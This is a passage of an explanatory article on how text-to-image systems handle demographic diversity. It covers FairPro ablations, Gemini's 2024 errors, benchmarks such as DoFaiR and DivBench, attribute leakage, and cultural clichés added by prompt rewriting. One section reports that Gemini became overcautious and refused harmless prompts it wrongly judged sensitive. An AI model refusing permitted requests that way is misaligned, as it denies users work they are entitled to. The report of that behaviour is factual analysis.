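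### A fixed fairness instruction did not help

A developer would find it much easier to write one fairness instruction and use it for every request. Park and colleagues tested how much FairPro depends on tailoring the instruction by removing parts of the method and measuring the skew on the 256 occupation prompts:

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
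| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Written after thinking about bias, without the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Written for the user's prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro in two runs, one to list stereotypes and one to write | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction worsened the score in both models, by 0.021 and 0.015. The December 2025 text reports "only minimal bias reduction" from such instructions, which contradicts its own table.

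It is less certain that the fixed instruction did any real harm. With InternVL3's labels, SANA 1.5's score rose by 0.005 and Qwen-Image's fell by 0.002. The two forms of FairPro do almost the same thing, yet their scores in SANA 1.5 differ by 0.045, more than twice the supposed harm. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the fixed instruction brought no benefit with either judge.

Including the user's prompt made the biggest difference, lowering the score by about 0.06 in both models compared with the fixed instruction, even without step-by-step reasoning. Having the language model reason about bias without the user's prompt lowered the score by only 0.03, to about the level the generators reached with no system prompt.

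This makes sense because engineers come out as men by default and dental assistants as women, so a correction has to add women to one and men to the other. A general sentence about fairness doesn't specify which to add. The ethical clauses that Bansal and colleagues added to user prompts had the same weakness.

However, the ablation tested only a narrow kind of fixed prompt. Park and colleagues asked the language model for a fair system prompt, and it wrote one without knowing the user's prompt or being told to consider biases. They did not test a careful conditional rule like the one ChatGPT had in December 2023, which told the model to state a gender and a descent for each person. Such a rule is fixed, but its effect depends on the user's prompt. The ablation is therefore good evidence against generic appeals to fairness, but little evidence about detailed rules.

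A drawback of tailored instructions is that nobody can review them in advance. A developer can read, test and publish a fixed rule, but FairPro writes new text for every request, with some randomness in the wording. A reviewer can inspect only the prompt that generates the text and a sample of the results.

### Why did rewriting the user's prompt do so little?

Park and colleagues also had the same language models rewrite the user's prompt while leaving the default system prompt in place. Qwen-Image's score fell slightly, from 0.859 to 0.850, and SANA 1.5's rose from 0.857 to 0.862. They took this as support for changing the system prompt rather than the user's prompt.

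One reason for doubt is their example, in which the rewriter turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". The new prompt specifies no gender, age or ethnicity, and "diverse" describes the settings, not the person. If the other rewrites were similar, the experiment tested only vague rewriting.

Methods that name attributes have done better. Nizam and Davis cut squared distance by 69–91%, equivalent to roughly 44–70% on an unsquared scale like the one Park and colleagues used. That is still far more than FairPro's 6–10%, although the models, categories and numbers of pictures differ too much for an exact comparison. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a study of diversity in image models, also reports that models tend to perform better when prompts state attributes explicitly.

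The missing attribute is probably not the whole explanation, though. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts for Qwen-Image and scored the results from 0 to 100. A picture earned points only if it still matched the original prompt, and it earned more the less stereotyped it was:

| Information given to the rewriter | Score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27.4 |
| None | 26.6 |
| The closest stereotype in a database | 30.3 |
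| The closest stereotype, with the right one removed from the database | 26.2 |
| The right stereotype for the prompt | 36.0 |

Without a stereotype to work from, the rewriter turned "a mover helping with relocation" into a professional mover in work clothes. Given the stereotype that movers are men, it added "regardless of gender". That phrase doesn't name an attribute either, yet across the test the rewriter did much better when it had the right stereotype. This fits the FairPro ablation, where the gains came from working out what was likely to go wrong with each prompt. Most of the benefit disappeared when the stereotype came from a database search, which found the right one for only 40% of prompts.

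The result is less certain than it appears in the table because the same language model wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. Dai and colleagues had InternVL3 rescore 297 of the scenes. The pictures were still less stereotyped with the right information, but the combined score did not improve significantly.

Naming an attribute also does not guarantee that it appears in the image. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. When Dai and colleagues prompted it for "a woman mover", every picture they sampled showed a man.

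A direct test would compare FairPro with randomly chosen attributes on the same model and prompts. Park and colleagues came close, since a quarter of their prompts, such as "Female acupuncturist", add only an attribute to an occupation. But they didn't score that attribute, so the results don't show how often Qwen-Image or SANA 1.5 depicted it.

### How far the result carries

Park and colleagues' scores improve as the generated images approach an even split, whatever the occupation. A generator that matched the share of women among US nurses would score about 0.81 for gender, almost the same as Qwen-Image's average with FairPro.

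FairPro also made SANA 1.5's pictures match their prompts slightly less well. Park and colleagues measured the match with CLIP, which scores the similarity between a picture and a text. SANA 1.5's score fell from 0.275 to 0.262 on occupation prompts and from 0.296 to 0.279 on prompts with one stated attribute, with smaller drops on the longer prompts. Qwen-Image's score barely changed. Some of the drop may come from CLIP itself, which has also learned gender stereotypes and may score a picture of a male nurse lower than one of a female nurse. But SANA 1.5's pictures of the same occupation also became much less alike overall, so the new system prompts may have changed the scenes as well as the people.

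The improvement was smaller on prompts that Park and colleagues had not written. On 100 prompts from an older benchmark called TIBET, FairPro lowered the average from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image and from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA 1.5.

The researchers could replace the system prompt in the FairPro tests because all the models have public components. Commercial generators have hidden instructions that may already address diversity, and outsiders can't replace them. Their defaults are not obviously better. On Dai and colleagues' scenes, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 out of 5 for stereotyping, slightly above Qwen-Image, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image averaged 3.16 but returned no picture for 21% of requests.

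FairPro has the language model look for a lack of diversity in every request, but the benchmark tests it only on prompts about people in ordinary occupations, for whom variety is nearly always plausible. The results don't show what FairPro would do with a named person or a historical scene, which matters for any product.

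## How can a rule tell when diversity would be wrong?

A conditional rule should vary the demographics of the people shown for "a doctor" but not for "a founding father of the United States". Its condition is therefore a classifier that separates requests that leave a demographic attribute open from requests that don't. It can err through under-diversification, which leaves an open attribute to the image model's default, or over-diversification, which varies an attribute already determined by the user, history or the setting.

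### Four prompts

| Prompt | Already settled | Still open | Under-diversification | Over-diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Nothing | Gender, ethnicity, age | Almost every doctor is a white man | Not possible |
| "a founding father of the United States" | Gender and ethnicity, by history | Which founder, and so his age | The same old man every time | A Black or female founder |
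| "a family in rural Japan" | Ethnicity, for the most part, by place | Ages, number of children | Always a young couple with two children | Five relatives of five different descents |
| "a white male nurse" | Gender and ethnicity, by the user | Age | Every nurse is in his twenties | A woman, or an Asian man |

Even a simple program can tell that the nurse's race and gender are specified, because the prompt contains the words "white" and "male". Handling the founding father prompt correctly takes some knowledge of history. The word "father" implies a man, but the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity, so a program that looks only for racial terms would treat ethnicity as unspecified.

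The Japanese family is the hardest case because a place makes some ethnicities more likely without ruling out others. Some families in rural Japan have a foreign-born parent, so a picture of such a family isn't wrong, but it would be odd if most of the pictures showed one. A rule also can't treat every named country as determining ethnicity, as AlDahoul and colleagues' rule did. Doctors in Brazil, for example, have many different ancestries, so the classifier needs some information about the country.

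When the answer is uncertain, the developer has to weigh the two errors. Suppose an attribute is open with probability p. Varying it does less expected harm than leaving it alone if

p > cost of over-diversifying / (cost of over-diversifying + cost of under-diversifying)

If the two errors are equally bad, the rule should vary the attribute whenever p is above 50%. If over-diversifying is four times as bad, p must be above 80%.

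A company may well consider over-diversifying worse than under-diversifying, if only because it is easier to notice. A skew toward white male doctors appears only when somebody counts many pictures, whereas a single picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform is enough to embarrass the company.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were angrily sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Other pictures showed female popes. Users also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February, as Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

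The company explained itself the next day in a post by a senior vice president. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had wanted a range of people for open requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. A user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural context, should have received exactly that. Raghavan gave two reasons why this had not happened:

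- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

The missing exceptions are clearly a case of over-diversification, and they explain the Viking images. The growing caution is a separate fault, because a refusal produces no picture. That caution could explain why Gemini refused a request for a white veterinarian, but not why the refusals seemed to affect white people in particular. Raghavan wrote only that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

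In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Google began to restore the feature in late August 2024, six months after pausing it, using a newer model, Imagen 3. At first, only paying subscribers had access.

Not all the later models have erred towards too much variety. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced too little in Balestri's test, where its images for open prompts showed almost only white people.

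### Tuning or a hidden instruction?

Google confirmed what it had aimed for and what went wrong, but not how the system worked. Its word "tuned" might mean that Google trained a model further or adjusted written instructions. OpenAI, for instance, used the same word for changes to ChatGPT's system prompt.

Users circulated text that they said was a hidden instruction telling Gemini to add genders and ethnicities to their prompts. Raghavan's post did not mention any such instruction. Such text is weak evidence if it comes from the chatbot itself, because a language model can make up an answer when asked for its instructions. In the newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias*, Popular AI (2026) also warns that neither a bad picture nor a chatbot's explanation is enough to establish the cause.

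Gemini's pictures of Black Vikings could have come from a hidden instruction or from training. A rule that added ethnicities to every prompt about people would produce them, and so might a model that Google had trained to vary people without enough counterexamples. With DALL·E 2, outsiders had independent evidence from the signs in the pictures, as well as OpenAI's confirmation. For Gemini, a hidden instruction is plausible but unconfirmed.

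### Measuring the loss of historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how often a request for diversity leads to a false picture of the past, which the Gemini pictures don't show. They had GPT-4o propose historical events from many periods and cultures, and groups of people who took part in them. Software then searched Wikipedia for each group, and GPT-4o used the results to label which races or genders were involved and which made up the largest share. The benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

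Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a request for diversity. They worded that request in two ways, either asking for people "from diverse racial groups" or using Bansal and colleagues' wording, that anyone can have the role irrespective of race. They then used the FairFace classifier to sort the faces into seven racial groups.

One of the scores is the share of the seven groups that a picture gets right, either by including a group that was there or by leaving out one that wasn't. A picture of the founding fathers that shows white, Black and East Asian men is right about the white men and the four groups it leaves out, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. A picture with only Black men also scores 71%, because it is wrong about only two groups, Black and white. A small drop in this score can therefore reflect glaring mistakes.

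These are the results for race with DALL·E 3. "Extra groups" is the average number of racial groups in the picture beyond the number in the historical record, calculated from Wan and colleagues' percentages:

| Instruction | Groups correct, "diverse" wording | Extra groups | Groups correct, "irrespective" wording | Extra groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 | 64.9% | 1.3 |
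| Request for diversity | 56.6% | 2.0 | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 | 62.9% | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts stated by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 | 60.9% | 1.8 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both requests for diversity lowered the score by more than eight points, but they did not always do harm. The pictures became more racially varied in 54.7% of cases, and in 63.8% of those they also became less accurate, so both changes occurred in about a third of all cases. The results for gender show the same pattern, but one row for DALL·E 3 is identical to one for Stable Diffusion, so the figures for race are more reliable.

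The pictures were already inaccurate without a request for diversity. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting may have contributed, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 has no rewriting step and scored about the same, at 63.7%. Part of the apparent error probably comes from the classifier, FairFace. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checked FairFace against people's labels for 100 generated pictures and found that it got race wrong about 20% of the time. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a picture with five faces has about a two-in-three chance of at least one wrong label, which can add a group that isn't there. The comparison between rows is more reliable than the scores, since FairFace labelled all the pictures.

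### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to establish the facts before choosing anyone's attributes. For "a founding father", it would work like this:

1. The software takes the event and the role from the request.
2. A language model states who took part, or the software retrieves passages about them from Wikipedia for the language model to summarise.
3. The language model writes those facts into the image prompt, for example that the founders were white men.
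4. The image model draws the picture from a prompt that contains both the facts and the request for diversity.

DALL·E 3 was more accurate with retrieved facts than without any request for diversity. When a language model stated the facts from memory instead, accuracy was lower, and with the "irrespective" wording it stayed below its level without a diversity request.

Wan and colleagues also told the language model to think step by step, which they describe as a failure. In one example, the model correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned how to include women because the prompt had asked for diversity. "Failure" is too strong for race, though, because the step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to the diversity request.

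The retrieval method had a considerable advantage in this test. It searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that Wan and colleagues used to create the correct answers, so an error or gap in Wikipedia could affect both the method and the answers and go unnoticed. They also tested the remedy only on DALL·E 3, because Stable Diffusion couldn't produce meaningful pictures from such long prompts.

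Retrieval works best when a request names an event with a written record. *Synthetic History* (2025), a benchmark of pictures of the past, covers broad periods and everyday activities, for which it could not establish a factual baseline. It relied on a language model's estimates of who was likely to have taken part and called the result coarse. A rule faces the same difficulty with a prompt like "people dancing in the eighteenth century", because the prompt names no country and no single record can show who took part.

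### Testing for both errors

Wan and colleagues' benchmark covers only people whose make-up history has settled. A system that never diversified anything could do well on it and still draw every doctor as a white man. *Beyond Overcorrection* tests for both errors with a set of 60 prompts called DivBench. Twenty are open, such as "farmer" and "ceo", 20 have a settled gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and 20 have a settled race, such as "samurai". Each image model made 100 pictures per prompt, and the scores were

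precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

If a model draws only men for "ceo", the gender it shows is correct but women are missing, so its precision for gender is 1 and its recall is 1/2. If it draws men and women for "pope", where only men are correct, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1. Low recall means under-diversification, and low precision means over-diversification.

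Most of the nine models tested, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, had high precision and poor recall. Under-diversification was thus the more common fault in 2025, although Gemini's error had received far more attention. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the best recall of the nine but lower precision because it sometimes added variety where it didn't belong. A single complaint mentioned in Popular AI is consistent with this result. In September 2025, a user complained that Firefly mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

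The researchers then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering every picture towards a random gender and race improved recall but hurt precision, because it varied these attributes for popes as well as for chief executives. The other two remedies first had Llama 3 fill in a sentence about the subject's face with the genders and racial descents that fit the prompt, repeating this several times and keeping the majority answer. Steering only the attributes that Llama left open worked better than random steering. Writing Llama's choices into the prompt worked best, with higher precision and recall than Firefly.

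The majority vote helps only with random mistakes. If Llama answered correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a vote of three would be right about 90% of the time. But if Llama has wrongly learned that all samurai had some trait, it will probably repeat the mistake in every answer, and the vote won't correct it.

Some of DivBench's labels are also doubtful, which matters with only 60 prompts. It treats "president of the united states" as male because no woman has held the office. That is right for a picture of a past president but may not be for an illustration of a novel set in 2050. It also treats "olympic medal winner" as having a settled race, which is hard to understand because people of many races have won medals. The researchers describe their labels as one possible categorisation among many.

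### Does the system know enough to decide?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models get the relevant facts right. They collected 19 US statistics, such as employment and life expectancy, and asked which gender or race had the highest and lowest figure. GPT-4o answered correctly 96% of the time for gender and 55% for race, where guessing among four groups would give 25%. They also asked the four image models for a portrait of a person who represented the highest or lowest figure. The image models' accuracy was 49% to 58% for gender and 23% to 30% for race, little better than guessing.

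The image test is fairly artificial, since hardly anyone asks for a portrait that represents an employment rate. Still, the gap supports having a language model make the decision instead of the image model. The language model may also need to look up facts, given GPT-4o's score for race.

Huang and colleagues also proved that accuracy and variety conflict when both apply to the same request. If a model answers a question with k options correctly in a share a of its attempts, the highest possible entropy of its answers is

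[−a log a − (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two options, a model's entropy can reach 1 if it is right half the time, but only 0.47 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 100%. The proof still allows a system to depict the founding fathers accurately and vary the demographics of doctors, as long as it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

Research on text-only language models faces the same problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating all groups alike, when some questions call for recognising a real difference. But treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. The researchers got unpromising results from their first attempts to improve the models' judgement of context, and they suggest giving models more human guidance about when differences matter.

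The wording of a request may not be enough to show whether an effort to increase diversity is appropriate. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) includes two nearly identical questions about whether there should be efforts to raise the representation of certain social groups, one about sewing machine operators and the other about university and college teachers. In the study, the correct answer is equal treatment for the operators but a targeted effort for the teachers, because of existing disparities among teachers. A model needs facts about each occupation to answer both questions correctly.

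### OpenAI's test of ahistorical pictures

In 2025, OpenAI tested for over-diversification with prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", which describe people whose demographics it considered uniform. The images matched those demographics 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for the image generation in GPT-4o. OpenAI described the test as saturated, meaning that it left little room for improvement. The company did not publish the full list of prompts, and a test with harder cases, such as the family in rural Japan, might leave more room.

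A model could score high on this test alone because its images lack variety. DALL·E 3 drew mostly white people for open prompts, and doing the same for the founding fathers gives the right answer. The result for 4o is more encouraging because it also produced more variety than DALL·E 3 on open prompts. Its improvement on both errors suggests that it was better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

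The test left out prompts in which the user specified the demographics. For those, OpenAI expects the model to do as the user asks, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". A user who asks for a Black founding father on a poster for a musical should therefore get one. This implies an order of priority that ChatGPT's instructions of December 2023 did not spell out. A rule should follow the user's words first, then history and setting, and apply the default mix only to demographics that these leave open.

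### When rewriting adds too much

Over-diversification can also add people whom the user did not request. OpenAI reported that early versions of DALL·E 3 had trouble with "over-grounding", in which the rewriting step added unnecessary details to a prompt. In one example, it put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom. Checking whether the original request included people would have prevented this.

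Even an appropriate addition to a prompt can change more of the picture than intended. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one included the word "Japanese". Adding the word changed the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him.

The user may also have settled an attribute in an earlier request. Popular AI quotes a July 2022 complaint from a user who was making a storyboard with DALL·E 2 and found that the characters' ethnicity changed between pictures. Each prompt was open on its own, so a rule applied to one prompt at a time would have classified it correctly and still made the characters inconsistent. The classifier needs the earlier pictures or a description of them.

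In January 2024, a developer made a different complaint about a request for a child named Kate making pizza with friends. DALL·E 3 rewrote the prompt to describe the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified, which would have left the choice to the image model's default.

### The cost to users who know what they want

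Automatic rewriting can also take control away from a user with a definite picture in mind. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Each of 1,893 participants saw a target picture and had to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. They were randomly assigned to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged. The participants didn't know about the rewriting.

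Software scored each result by its similarity to the target. Without prompt rewriting, DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 by 0.0164, a modest advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting, it led by only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the advantage (margin of error 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't fit the target. The true loss may be slightly larger, because GPT-4 still altered some of the prompts it was supposed to leave alone.

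The study compared GPT-4's general rewriting with an attempt to switch it off, and did not test diversity rules. The target pictures came from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. The study therefore does not show how much adding genders or ethnicities to prompts contributed to the 58%.

A second experiment suggests that the harm depends on how much the user has already decided. Another 1,857 participants designed logos from short descriptions, with no target to match, and rewriting their prompts made no significant difference. Peinl's proposal to leave elaborate prompts unchanged fits both results, but a prompt's length is only a rough guide to how much the user has decided. "A white male nurse" is only four words long, but it specifies race and gender, so only the nurse's age is left for a diversity rule to vary.

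## What can wording not control?

Even when a rule adds a suitable attribute to a prompt, the image model may apply it to the wrong person or change other parts of the image. For example, if the rule changes a request for two musicians to include an Asian guitarist, the model may apply "Asian" to the other musician instead. The added word may also affect clothes, scenery or age in ways the developer didn't intend.

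### One word, two musicians

In a 2023 example, OpenAI asked DALL·E 3 for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar in a dimly lit concert venue. One version of the prompt called the guitarist Asian and the other called him African, but neither gave the violinist's ethnicity. The violinist also looked Asian when the prompt called the guitarist Asian, while calling him African had no such effect on her appearance.

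This is attribute leakage, in which a descriptor meant for one person also changes another person or the scene. OpenAI didn't explain why the two words had different effects, and it printed only one row of pictures for each, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer can't assume a rule that works with one ethnicity will work the same way with another.

Grammar ties "Asian" to "man" in a prompt, but that tie can weaken once the text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The image model FLUX.1-dev, for example, uses two encoders, as *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) explains. One produces numbers for the individual words. The other condenses the whole prompt into a single set of 768 numbers, which affects the entire picture. This set can encode that somebody is Asian, but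 not where that person is in the picture. The attention layers can then blend the features of neighbouring people.

The problem is worse in the early steps, when there are no separate people to attach a word to. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön trained a small program to find each person's outline in FLUX's internal activity. The program worked best at about the fourth of 21 steps, and earlier activity was too unstructured to separate people reliably.

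Models make the same kind of mistake with objects. Given the prompt "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", an example from *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a model may put the colours on the wrong objects.

The prompt can also describe the violinist, as ChatGPT's December 2023 rule required by asking for each person's descent and gender. The violinist's descent is then no longer left open for "Asian" to leak into, but the model can still give a description to the wrong person.

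### How often do current models mix people up?

Tian and colleagues measured such mix-ups on 508 real photographs of two to four people. They had the image model reconstruct each photograph from a reference picture of every person, a picture of the empty background, and a prompt that described "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on in an average of 474 words.

Software then compared each generated person with everyone in the original. Two of the real people may already look alike, so Tian and colleagues subtracted that resemblance. If the generated Subject A was still unusually close to the real Subject B, they counted A as confused with B.

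| Model | People with a face like the wrong person's | People with an appearance, such as clothes, like the wrong person's | Pictures with a face that blends several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1% | 3.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 12.8% | 4.7% | 24.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 36.1% | 5.7% | 53.7% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 36.2% | 37.5% | 31.5% |
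| OmniGen2 | 30.7% | 34.5% | 26.5% |

The two best models, from Google and OpenAI, usually put the right clothes on each person but mixed up about one face in eight. For a diversity rule, mixing up faces is worse than mixing up clothes, because viewers judge much of a person's ethnicity or age from the face. HunyuanImage's low rate of blending is misleading, because 45.6% of its faces resembled neither the right person nor anyone else in the photograph.

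These rates don't carry over directly to "an Asian guitarist" because the models worked from reference pictures as well as words, and nobody scored ethnicity. But the test shows that long, separate descriptions of each person don't prevent mix-ups. *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), which evaluated about 30 models, also found that even the best had trouble drawing the right number of people and keeping their faces distinct.

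### One correction for everyone in the picture

A model that avoids a stereotype in portraits of one person can still show it when drawing two people together. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) tests this with pairs of roles that have opposite gender stereotypes, such as the two in its title. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report that more than 74% of DALL·E 3's images of such pairs showed a gender bias, even where the model had gone against the stereotype for one person alone. A developer who tests a rule only on portraits would miss this bias.

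Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also measured the effect of applying one correction to a whole picture. They requested groups of two to four people in 30 occupations, without specifying demographics. One method, Embedding Arithmetic, takes the average difference between prompts with and without a demographic word and adds it to the encoded prompt, so everyone in the picture gets the same correction. Their own method finds each person during generation and corrects that part of the picture separately. They scored the variety of race and gender within each picture from 0, if everyone belongs to the same group, to 1, if the people are as mixed as their number allows.

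| Correction | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One for the whole picture | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| One for each person | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The single correction made the racial mix more even across all of FLUX's pictures, but it made individual pictures less mixed than they were without any correction. Before the correction, one racial group made up about 81% of the faces. Afterwards, each of the four groups in the test was within six percentage points of 25%. Individual pictures became less mixed because the method varied the nurses' race from one picture to the next while keeping it uniform within each picture.

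The separate corrections did much better within pictures, though they balanced the races less evenly overall. Choosing each person's race and gender independently and with equal odds from the test's eight combinations would give an average score of about 0.85, so 0.79 and 0.83 are close to that.

A written rule that changes "a group of nurses" to "a group of Black nurses" has the same tradeoff as the single correction. Describing each nurse separately avoids this in theory, but the sentence can't specify which part of the image each description applies to.

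### Snow in every Swiss scene

Demographic words can change objects as well as people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares images of objects generated from prompts with and without a demographic group, and finds differences in details such as a car's body type. When the prompt named no group, the objects most resembled those generated for some combination of middle-aged people, white people and men. In OpenAI's "Japanese" newspaper reader example, the background also changed along with the man's face.

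The rewriting step can add such associations in words before the image model starts. Urman and colleagues tested this in a September 2026 audit of 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", from 14 areas of life including transport, politics and holidays. They submitted each scene once in English without a location, then added a location and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, using 31 pairings of language and place across 15 languages. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, and studied the rewritten prompts separately from the images. The audit covers cultural context, not race or gender.

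Their first measure, markedness, is how far a location moves the rewritten prompt away from the version without one:

markedness = 1 − similarity(rewritten "a living room", rewritten "a living room in Italy")

A score of 0 means that the software measured no difference in meaning between the two texts. Some distance is appropriate, since an Italian living room may well look different, so the useful comparison is between places. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3. A scene without a location is therefore closest to an American one. Language may explain part of the gap, because the baseline and American prompts were both in English.

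The second measure, flattening, is high when a few typical words turn up whatever the topic:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. The word "chalet" contributes little to spread if a rewriter adds it only to prompts about Swiss houses, but a lot if the rewriter also adds it to prompts about advertising and policing.

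The Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest, while the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Only 15–22% of the vocabulary added for the Swiss and Nordic contexts was distinctive, but the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" were added to scenes unrelated to winter or mountains. The same tendency to add stereotypical local details explains why DALL·E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground.

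### Does the rewriting cause the stereotype?

An image model might draw snow in Switzerland regardless of what the prompt rewriter adds. To separate the image model's influence from the rewriter's, Urman and colleagues used SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, which have no rewriting step. They gave both models the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers applied their measures to the descriptions.

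The rewritten prompts raised average flattening from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX. The outback and kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only with the rewritten prompts. This is good evidence that the rewriting caused the change, because nothing else differed. India was a partial exception, since the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal to these stereotypes.

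This main test covers only four English-speaking contexts (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India) and one small rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano. A follow-up on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French and Italian with English prompts and their rewritten versions. Rewriting again added clichés, such as lederhosen and fondue, beyond any effect of the language. A larger rewriter might add fewer clichés, but the older DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 added much the same words to their rewritten prompts, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-5.4 nano.

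Extra cultural detail can also help, if it describes something the user asked for. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds this detail for objects that Stable Diffusion 2 draws badly, such as the hangari, a Korean utensil. It looks up the object on Wikipedia and the web. A language model then adds the useful facts to the prompt, scores the new prompt on criteria such as purpose, colour and shape, and revises it until the score is high enough or it runs out of attempts.

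Sixty-six people who knew one of eight countries well ranked four versions of each picture from 1 (best) to 4. The average rank for cultural representation improved from 2.73 with the plain prompt to 2.18 with the refined one. Pictures made by adding the retrieved text without refining it matched their descriptions slightly less well than those made with the plain prompt. So the rewriter has to select the facts that are relevant to the picture and leave out others, such as facts about koalas when the prompt asks for a politician.

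### Neutral wording in nine languages

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by leaving out demographic words and describing people neutrally. The study used five open models, nine languages and 3,630 prompts, with 100 pictures for each prompt. It covered 150 occupations with direct prompts, such as "an accountant", and indirect ones, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession".

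The bias score was the average distance of one gender's share from 0.5. With 100 pictures per prompt, a generator equally likely to show either gender would still score about 0.04 by chance.

All five models showed substantial bias, but the bias didn't correspond to the grammar of the prompt language. Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender, yet images from prompts in those languages were also skewed. One model, MultiFusion, was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns.

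The indirect descriptions reduced the bias considerably on average, but left it well above the level a coin flip would produce. They also changed the composition of the pictures, because describing an occupation by its activity tends to produce a person at work in a busy scene, whereas a job title tends to produce a portrait. This is a drawback for users who want portraits. With indirect descriptions, MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to make 100 pictures with a visible face, up from 109 with direct prompts.

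German writers have another way to avoid choosing a gender. "Jurist" is a male lawyer or a lawyer in general, "Juristin" is a female lawyer, and "Jurist\*in", with a "gender star", is meant to include everyone. Friedrich and colleagues looked at how a text encoder splits these words:

- "Juristin" becomes the stem "Jurist" and the feminine ending "in".
- "Jurist\*in" becomes the same stem, a star and the same ending.

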